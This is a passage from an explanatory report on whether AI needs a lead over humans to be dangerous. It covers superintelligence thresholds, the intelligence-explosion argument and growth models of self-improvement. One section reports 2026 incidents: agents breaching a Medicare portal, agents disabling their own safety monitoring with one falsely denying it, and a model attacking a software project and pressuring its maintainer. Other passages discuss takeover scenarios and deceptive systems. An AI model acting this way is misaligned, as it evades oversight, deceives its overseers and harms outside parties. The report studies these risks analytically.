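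Some of these models already beat leading human experts at particular tasks that confer power, as the results on codebreaking and persuasion in the previous section show. Carlsmith's standard is stricter, because a system must be able to automate such a task almost completely. The persuasion experiments, for example, covered written conversations, and a political campaign involves much more. But a system could meet this standard while remaining worse than people at many other things, so the weaknesses of present models do not show that such a system is far away.

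### Superiority over all of humanity

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a much broader lead. In his scenarios, one system may have to overcome all the governments, companies and armies that oppose it, so it needs an advantage large enough to make up for its lack of resources. In a 2002 passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Bostrom warns that people might mistakenly give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate them, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". That assumption is open to dispute, as the previous section explained.

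Bostrom regards catastrophe as the likely default, but Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are concerned with AI that is smarter than any living human and smarter than humanity collectively. They write, in a passage quoted in *Book Review*, an online discussion of the book, that if anyone builds such a system with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They treat superintelligence built this way as sufficient for catastrophe, without claiming that anything weaker is safe.

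The same passage applies the term "artificial superintelligence" to a system that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. That is a lower standard, because a machine could outdo each person and still lose to eight billion people working together. In the LessWrong discussion *Why are we giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly?*, one contributor separates the two meanings and doubts that a machine of the weaker kind would be all that threatening in itself. The difference might not last long in practice, since whoever had one such machine could run many copies of it.

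A review in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, objects that the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. On the second question, Yudkowsky and Soares compare people to an amateur playing a top chess program, where anyone can predict that the program will win even though nobody can predict its moves. The comparison is a good reply to critics who demand a detailed account of how the machine would win, but it does not establish how large a lead the machine would need if it started with far fewer resources than people have.

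### No dangerous level

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor restate their position, argues that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Before a more capable model can affect society, someone has to turn it into a product, customers have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. People can intervene at each stage. Many of the limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. Capability still matters on this view. Narayanan and Kapoor are planning an early-warning system to detect when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields, but they say that reaching that level will not always be enough to transform a field.

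Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous systems to fail long before anyone trusts them with important decisions. If a robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so a system that took instructions this literally would never get control of the world's resources. A deceptive system might behave well only until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to help detect it.

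Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to establish whether it is. Similarly, in early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is different, because it depends on events that nobody can know in advance.

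*AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects would not make AI a normal technology, since they might be gradual only at first. A greater problem is that the safeguards depend on people choosing to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor show that people sometimes do and sometimes don't. Among self-driving car developers, Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the leader, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and dropped out. With social media, harm was hard to trace to a particular product, competition pushed companies to use recommendation algorithms more heavily, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some uses of AI will resemble social media, and want regulators to gather evidence early. That may help, but it doesn't ensure that institutions will react in time.

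Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to describe the danger without comparing machines to people at all:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

Here $C_{\text{AI}}(t)$ stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time $t$, and $C_{\text{control}}(t)$ for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and stop these systems. Neither has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate $G$. $G$ can grow while the intelligence gap stays the same, for example if a company dismisses the engineers who monitored its AI. A growing $G$ is not necessarily unsafe, because the safeguards may have been stronger than they needed to be.

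### Misbehaving agents in 2026

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

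ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two other cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. During a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to pressure its maintainer. The testers had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that no harm resulted.

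None of these agents was superintelligent, so AI systems can act against people's wishes and do some harm without a broad lead over humans. The incidents also pose a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect systems to prove themselves in minor tasks before anyone trusts them with major ones. Good behaviour in earlier tasks is less reassuring if an agent may later weaken the monitoring meant to catch its failures. The British case also complicates their distinction between development and deployment, since the model acted on the outside world while researchers were still testing it.

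The incidents are much weaker evidence about takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki break the path to an existential catastrophe into steps: an AI system starts a hazardous process, the process has serious effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and efforts to recover fail. Evidence for one step does not necessarily support the others. The Medicare breach had real effects, but they did not spread.

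Carlsmith's argument also treats costly misbehaviour and takeover as separate premises. In the first, misaligned systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage. In the second, this power-seeking grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power. The known harm from the 2026 incidents is far below $1 trillion, and it is unclear whether the agents were seeking power. OpenAI suggested that the agents that weakened its monitoring might only have been too persistent, though it had no satisfying explanation.

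Concluding that takeover is impossible would be just as wrong. The harm may have been small because the agents could not do more, because they were not trying to, or because people stopped them. If the agents lacked the ability, that protection will disappear as models improve. Good safeguards might last longer, but a government did not hear about the breach for three months, which does not suggest that the safeguards were good.

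### Three test cases

Three imaginary cases show how the positions differ. In the first, a drug company has a single AI system that equals the best human expert in its field and works only inside the company. In the second, a laboratory has built a machine vastly superior to all of humanity, but it runs on a computer with no access to the outside world. In the third, AI systems run most of a country's economy, although each is somewhat worse than a competent employee and far cheaper. The table applies each position's criteria to these cases, which the proponents of these positions did not discuss themselves.

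| Position | One expert-level system in one company | A vastly superior system without outside access | Mediocre systems running most of an economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lead needed (Kulveit and colleagues, Kasirzadeh) | Not dangerous alone | Not dangerous while isolated | Dangerous |
| Human ability in large numbers (Karnofsky) | Not dangerous unless it multiplies | Not dangerous while isolated | Dangerous only if they reach human ability and act together |
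| Superiority at tasks that confer power (Carlsmith) | Just below the threshold | Above the threshold if it plans and is strategically aware, but no threat until deployed | Below the threshold unless they outperform the best humans together |
| Superiority over humanity (Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares) | Below the threshold | Dangerous once built | Below the threshold |
| No dangerous level (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Depends on what the company lets it do | Not dangerous while isolated | Serious harm, but unlikely to be existential |

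The drug company's system is not an existential threat on any of these views, but small changes could alter that. Karnofsky would start to worry if the company ran millions of copies. A slight improvement would take the system past the best human expert, and Carlsmith's concern would then depend on whether its skill confers power and whether it plans with an awareness of power. Expertise in drug design could be dangerous because it might extend to designing poisons, unlike expertise in medieval poetry.

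Writers disagree most about isolated machines. Carlsmith does not require an APS system to have any particular opportunities for action, so a machine that can only answer questions could qualify, but his premise about harm concerns deployed systems. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction applies to anyone who builds a superintelligence, whether or not they deploy it. Vinge's argument that confinement would fail gives one reason to agree with them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a machine is possible, but they treat isolation as an external limit that greater ability would not remove.

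Even the decisive scenario, as Kasirzadeh reconstructs it, assumes that the superintelligence has extensive connections to the world's infrastructure. Complete isolation would therefore make the machine harmless, but also useless, because nobody could read its answers. Its owners would have spent a fortune on it and would want to use it. The question is whether they could use its answers without it influencing them in ways they didn't notice.

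The mediocre systems are the least able machines of the three cases, but they are the ones that most concern Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect serious harm from them, such as greater inequality, job losses and damage to democracy. They rank such risks above takeover, but do not expect them to be existential. Much depends on whether people could take the economy back, which they could do if managers can overrule the systems and hire staff again. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this might not stay possible, because people stop training for a job once they expect machines to take it over, so after a generation there might be no staff to hire.

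### Disagreements about facts and about catastrophe

Evidence could in principle settle some of these disputes, such as whether isolation would hold, whether copies would cooperate, and whether people would resist automation in time. Other disputes are about what counts as a catastrophe, so they would remain even if everyone agreed on what will happen.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, uses "catastrophe" to mean a single decisive event, not a series of events that is bad only in total. By that definition, a gradual loss of control cannot be an existential catastrophe, even if it is complete. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis drops the requirement of a single event. Two people could therefore expect the same future and still disagree about whether AI poses an existential risk, because only one of them follows Ord's usage.

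Definitions also differ over how bad and how lasting the harm must be. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, but allows eventual recovery. They call it existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Sotala sets the threshold for catastrophe at ten million deaths. If automation put a billion people out of work but killed few of them, it would be a catastrophe for Grey and Segerie but not for Sotala. Grey and Segerie's definition therefore makes it easier to argue that AI with no lead over people could cause a catastrophe.

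The hardest case is a future in which people prosper but are no longer in charge. Kulveit and colleagues would regard this as an enormous loss even if living standards never fell. Sienicki and Sienicki consider it existential only if the loss of control is permanent. Carlsmith does not assume that people should always keep power, but objects to their losing it to systems they no longer control. Anyone who would accept a comfortable life under machine government has less reason to fear mediocre systems, and may see danger only in machines that could kill or impoverish people.

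Researchers can at least partly measure whether people are losing influence. Labour has received about 60% of US national output for more than a century. A steady fall in that share towards zero would be a sign that the economy was ceasing to depend on people, even if the machines doing the work were no more intelligent than people.

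## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

A dangerous gap between human and machine intelligence could open quickly if machines took over improving machines. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed every person at every intellectual activity, since designing machines is one of those activities.

This reasoning depends on three premises, and Good wrote down only the first:

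1. Designing machines is one intellectual activity among others, so a machine that is good at all of them will be good at design.
2. Better designers make proportionately better designs.
3. The process can continue, with each new machine designing the next.

Good's machine surpasses any individual, but it takes a team to design a computer. A machine could be a better engineer than anyone at the company that built it and still do worse than the whole company, in which case it could not design its own successor. Running thousands of copies might solve this problem if they worked well together.

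*The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers 2012) repeats a parody of Good's argument that Chalmers heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. Suppose we train a superteacher who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would believe this. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. Defenders of Good's argument have to show that designing machines is different.

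### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument its most careful form. He distinguished three levels of machine intelligence:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++** is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse.

He then argued that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. Each step holds only if there are no defeaters, which are things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a successful ban on the research would be a defeater.

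Chalmers supports the step to AI by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who plan ahead should be able to produce it faster. The argument from evolution is weaker than it looks, because even if intelligence evolved through an extraordinary stroke of luck, we would still find ourselves on a planet where it had happened. In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half.

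The step from AI to AI+ requires an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at sex does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more accurate emulation is only a closer copy of the same brain. Machine learning is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, and developers have been extending it for years, so the step from AI to AI+ is now the easiest of the three to accept.

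The explosion happens in the step to AI++. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI<sub>1</sub> and uses δ (delta) for its lead over its creator. If AI<sub>1</sub> can create an AI<sub>2</sub> that is ahead of it by at least δ, and each successor can do the same, the series will eventually reach AI++. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit without passing it. Chalmers replied that the steps in this series cannot shrink this way, because each is by definition at least δ. His reply is correct, but it doesn't show that every machine in the series could create a successor that far ahead.

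Chalmers bases this on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis has to hold only until AI++ is reached. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence and each machine is 10% more intelligent than its creator, that takes 49 generations.

The argument also works without a single scale of intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that improve along with it. If a machine were better at programming than people are, it could write a program that was better still, and that program might also be better at scientific reasoning. Chalmers adds that the process could in principle start below human level, if a system were good enough at improving itself.

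### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers groups the things that could prevent an explosion into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

Structural obstacles would keep any ability from amplifying itself. Human intelligence might already be close to the maximum, people might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might diminish with each generation. In a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, which eventually makes little difference. Even if that comparison is right, we would need a further reason to think that human intelligence is already near that point. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the limit, but he takes diminishing gains more seriously.

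Correlation obstacles would confine the explosion to abilities that matter little. Programming ability might increase greatly while the ability to wage war or make peace stayed the same. Chalmers replies that a very good designer might be able to build a system with abilities the designer lacks.

Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters: resources might run out, governments might stop the research, or the machines might not want successors. An AI+ system could conclude, as people might, that creating a more intelligent machine was against its interests. Chalmers thinks that if an explosion doesn't happen, the most likely reason is a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. But when he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try it, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build the machines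 first.

### Constant, shrinking and growing gains

An example shows how much depends on the proportionality thesis. Suppose the first AI+ system has an ability of 100 in an imaginary unit, and its first successor reaches 110. Each later generation might add another 10 points. Alternatively, the percentage gain might halve each time (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, an example from Chalmers), or it might stay at 10%, so that the gain in points keeps growing.

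| Generation | Constant gain (10 points) | Shrinking gain (10%, 5%, 2.5%...) | Growing gain (10% each time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 116 | 121 |
| 3 | 130 | 118 | 133 |
| 10 | 200 | 121 | 259 |
| 50 | 600 | 121 | 11,739 |

If the gains shrink this way, ability never gets past 122, even though every machine is better than its creator. So "each machine designs a better one" can stay true forever without an explosion. The three cases are identical after one generation, so we could not tell from a single success at self-improvement which case we were in.

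Whether the gains grow also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, steps of 10% are all the same size, so the same machines would show constant gains. Chalmers accepts this and restricts the argument to measures that roughly match our ordinary sense of how far apart two minds are. No existing measure of that kind covers machines far beyond human level.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

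In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats proportionality as a question about investment. A system can spend its mental work on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which then let it do more mental work. He calls the yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron, is above 1, and dies out if *k* is below 1.

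Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Many problems need exponentially more computing for each equal improvement. If a million units of work buy an improvement of 6, on a scale where ten million buy 7, then adding those 6 units to the original million buys almost nothing more.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while intelligent people reinvested their discoveries. AI joins this process and gradually speeds it up.
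- **Explosion (*k* far above 1).** People have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger brains or faster neurons. An AI can do the equivalent, so its growth could be much faster than ours.

Yudkowsky leans towards expecting an intelligence explosion, partly because of human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so natural selection does not seem to have needed exponentially more effort for each gain. He admits that this is a great simplification. The argument also concerns how hard it was for evolution to improve brains, and AI software may be harder or easier for an engineer to improve. He presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

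Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses a similar idea as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If effort doubles while recalcitrance stays the same, progress is twice as fast, but if recalcitrance also doubles, the rate of progress doesn't change. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, explains that Bostrom expects effort to rise sharply after a "crossover" point, when most of it comes from the AI itself. He also expects recalcitrance to fall, and concludes that the takeoff will probably take between minutes and years.

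The case for falling recalcitrance is the weaker part of the argument. Bostrom suggests that a new human-level system could improve quickly by reading a vast library or moving to more hardware. One reader of the guide objects that developers would already have used these easy gains to get the system to human level. The history of language models supports this objection, since developers trained them with enormous amounts of text and hardware long before they reached human level at most tasks.

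### Thorstad: ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may approach human intelligence but disputes the proportionality thesis. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first and each further catch takes longer. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because research effort rose 18-fold. Bostrom had used roughly this trend as an example of progress under constant effort.

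Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is that small differences between human designers can have large effects. Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the beginning of the field, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been as intelligent as he was without being able to design a computer, so the example is evidence about design ability, not about intelligence in general.

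These objections leave Chalmers without good evidence that proportionality holds for dozens of generations. They do not show that progress must slow down, because the number of researchers can grow faster than ideas get harder to find. If the next improvement takes twice as much work but there are four times as many AI researchers, it arrives in half the time. Thorstad rightly says that harder problems are hard for machines too, but the number of AI researchers can grow much faster than the number of human scientists. The next section covers growth models, which address whether that is enough.

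Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is also less damaging than he suggests. He says that a single bottleneck could halt an explosion. But in his example, where nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the remaining tenth can't be sped up at all, the work continues and can become nearly ten times faster. A bottleneck of this kind limits how quickly one generation follows another but doesn't limit how many generations there can be.

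He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and similarly modest gains in weather forecasting. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in 50 years, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good reason not to infer an explosion from hardware trends. The ratings are poor evidence that intelligence grows slowly, though, because a steady rise in Elo rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent.

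Physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the supply of energy, must eventually stop any growth. This is compatible with Chalmers's conclusion unless those limits are close to the human level of intelligence. Rapid growth can also end early. Thorstad cites a 1960 model which implied that the world's population would become infinite in 2026 if the trend continued.

How much this matters depends on the kind of explosion meant. Thorstad argues against growth by several orders of magnitude at an accelerating rate, and he reasonably asks for extraordinary evidence for it. Chalmers allows the explosion to take decades. If a hundredfold increase is enough for AI++, reaching it over 30 years would require growth of about 17% a year. Thorstad also concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Machines only a little more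 intelligent than the best humans would already count as AI+.

Defenders have begun to respond with evidence from machine learning. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) argue that this evidence makes strong growth plausible, and offer a mathematical model of when to expect it. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position, arguing that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but that self-improvement could still change AI capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

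### Chollet: intelligence depends on its surroundings

In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible because a mind cannot become more intelligent independently of its body, environment and culture. He noted that children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human abilities, that a gifted person 10,000 years ago had no books and few intellectual challenges, and that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. He concluded that civilisation as a whole builds AI, and that no single machine could replace it any more than a single person could. If he is right, the proportionality thesis fails, because a better brain in the same surroundings would not be a proportionately better designer.

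Yudkowsky answered point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He agrees that every mind needs some experience of its environment, but denies that it must need a lot or take decades to get it. Chalmers adds that if bodies and culture are essential, developers can give an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems. Language models have already absorbed a large part of written culture.

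Yudkowsky also asks why Chollet's argument doesn't rule out human beings. Chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and the cleverest chimpanzee cannot build a rocket, yet humans reached the Moon. Because human brains are so alike, as he had argued before, we can learn little about minds with a different design from the limits of the cleverest people.

His favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed what people had learned about the game over centuries. It shows that one system can outdo a whole human tradition. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could play millions of games and learn from each result. AI researchers often need slow, expensive experiments to find out whether an idea works. The three days also came after decades of human work on the hardware and algorithms.

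Chollet's strongest claim is that "our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same. He guesses that progress might be 50 times faster instead of 1,000, because the researchers would have to wait for their experiments. The figure is invented, but it is hard to believe there would be no speed-up.

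Yudkowsky is less convincing on the history of science. Chollet argued that physics, mathematics and medicine advance at a roughly steady pace even though each generation has better tools. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent decades but blames human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hold back a single machine. He gives no evidence for this explanation in the reply, and the same facts fit Thorstad's explanation that the easy discoveries have already been made.

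### Vinding and Hanson: the whole economy does the improving

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding points out that machines have long helped to build better machines. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who describes the chip-maker Intel as a self-improving superintelligence made up of people and computers. Intel's engineers design new chips on computers that run on the company's earlier ones. This loop has brought steady growth but no explosion, and Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company got larger.

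Vinding concludes that programmers are only one part of a system that also includes mines, factories and power stations. If the number of agents working on software suddenly grew a million times larger, hardware and energy would soon hold them back. In his view, asking whether intelligence can explode is therefore the same as asking whether the economy can. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, make a related distinction between intelligence, which belongs to an individual, and "techne", a wider ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools.

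This objection challenges Good's assumption that design is mainly intellectual work. It is strongest for hardware, since a chip design is useless without a factory, and weaker for software, since a better algorithm can run on existing chips immediately. The comparison with Intel is also limited, because faster chips helped Intel's engineers without making them more intelligent or more numerous, while AI that does research could replace the slowest part of the loop. MIRI adds that feedback loops differ enormously in speed, from compound interest to the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb.

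The economist Robin Hanson also expects progress to come from the economy as a whole. Yudkowsky attributes the combustion scenario to him, while noting that Hanson has not confirmed the description. On this view, no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, so none can get far ahead of the rest. Yet Hanson's models predict that an economy with human-level machine workers would take between a month and a year to double in size. At one doubling a month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson's view is therefore a reason to doubt that one project would leave all others behind, but not to expect slow change.

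Hanson has also called Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually lead to AI++ even without machines. Chalmers replies that this ignores the timescale. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, and at that rate they would rise only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the difference between a person and a mouse.

### Growth without a date or a speed

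If all the premises hold and no defeater intervenes, machine intelligence will go far beyond the human level. That conclusion depends mostly on the proportionality thesis, which nobody has established over more than a short range.

The argument does not imply a date for this, because Good described what would follow once a machine surpassed every person at every intellectual activity, and nobody has built such a machine. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, objected that in 60 years nobody had observed the sustained self-improvement that Good described. That absence is evidence against anyone who expected much weaker systems to set off an explosion, but it does not test Good's claim. A later section covers the separate question of whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

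The argument also does not establish how fast intelligence would grow. A savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially without ever causing a "wealth explosion", according to a blog post from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy. Fermi's reactor is an example from physics. With *k* at 1.0006, its output doubled every two minutes because a few of the neutrons came out late. If all the neutrons had come out at once, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*.

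The value of *k* does not include the generation time, which is how long one AI system takes to help build the next. Chalmers describes an extreme case in which each machine is twice as fast as the one before, so the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on. If physics allowed it, the infinite series would finish in four years. With a fixed generation time, the 49 generations that lead to a hundredfold increase would take 490 years at one generation per decade and less than a year at one per week.

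## What growth models say about self-improvement

Better AI systems can do more research on improving AI, but each further improvement takes more research to find. Most of the recent models of an intelligence explosion start from an equation for weighing these opposing effects. Charles Jones devised it in 1995 for whole economies, in which steady technological progress depends on a growing number of researchers.

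### The standard equation

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how modellers adapt the equation to AI. They usually let $A$ stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that if $A$ doubles, the same computers can run twice as many copies of a system. The rate at which $A$ grows is

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The parameter $\lambda$ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 41% more, because they repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The parameter $\beta$ (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ shows the two effects more clearly, because it gives growth as a percentage:

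$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta \, \frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

If people do the research and their number stays the same, the top of the fraction is fixed while the bottom keeps rising, so growth slows. To keep growth steady, society has to keep adding researchers.

Once AI can do all the research, every improvement in software also adds researchers. The amount of AI labour is the available compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so $L = CA$. Putting this into the first equation gives

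$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.8, $\beta$ is 0.6 and compute stays constant. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, which speeds up research by a factor of 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.74. But ideas have also become harder to find, which slows research by a factor of 2<sup>0.6</sup>, or 1.52. Growth is therefore 15% faster than before the doubling, so the next doubling comes sooner and adds another 15%. If we swap the two values, each doubling slows growth by 13%. So growth accelerates without limit in this model only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, which makes the exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$ greater than 1.

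The first pair of values gives an exponent of 1.2 and the second gives 0.8. The table shows how efficiency would grow in each case, starting from 1 at an initial rate of 100% a year.

| Years | Exponent 0.8 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | No finite value |

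With an exponent of 1.2, the curve has a vertical asymptote at five years, so efficiency passes every finite level before then. With an exponent of 0.8, efficiency still grows 32-fold in five years, but its growth rate halves. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become infinite. Modellers expect the equation to fit for a while and then fail as the system approaches some limit, much as exponential growth describes the early spread of an animal population but not its later size.

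### Measuring the returns to research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI automated all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. An explosion driven by software alone could be especially fast, because nobody would have to build chip factories first. Regulators who judged AI developers by how much hardware they had might also miss it.

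Their toy model measures progress in research papers. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two systems. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings take two months, three months and four and a half months, and progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, the doublings keep getting shorter, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Progress accelerates whenever each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

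Eth and Davidson summarise this in a number $r$, the number of times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. In the standard equation, $r$ equals $\lambda/\beta$, so an explosion requires $r$ above 1. Researchers can estimate $r$ before AI takes over the work by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort.

Epoch AI made such estimates for several kinds of software. Its central estimate of $r$ for image recognition was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. For chess programs it was 0.8, for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) 1.1, and for the amount of data that game-playing systems need 1.6. Eth and Davidson think these figures are too low for modern AI because they leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. Correcting for either omission might double the estimate, so they put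 $r$ at about 1 to 4. They then lower this range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, which would not be true with fixed hardware.

These adjustments are educated guesses, and the resulting range extends well above and well below the critical value of 1. Eth and Davidson therefore put the probability of a software explosion between 30% and 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed and people do not intervene.

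The value of $r$ strongly affects how fast software improves. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If $r$ is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, so software becomes 32 times better in about ten weeks. If $r$ is 0.7, the same improvement takes ten months and progress keeps slowing down. Even this slower progress would match the pace at which Eth and Davidson thought leading AI systems were improving in 2025, including gains from better and more numerous chips.

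In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill object that the data behind such estimates are poor. Many estimates measure research effort by the number of papers published in a field, which leaves out work the field borrows from others. For example, the design behind today's language models uses a technique that draws heavily on work in image recognition. Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language models in general roughly tripled. These figures imply an $r$ of about 0.96. This measure also leaves out outside research that OpenAI benefits from. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise $r$.

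Jones designed his growth equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Modellers now apply it to a workforce that might grow a thousandfold in a few years, and nobody has observed whether it holds when growth is that fast.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

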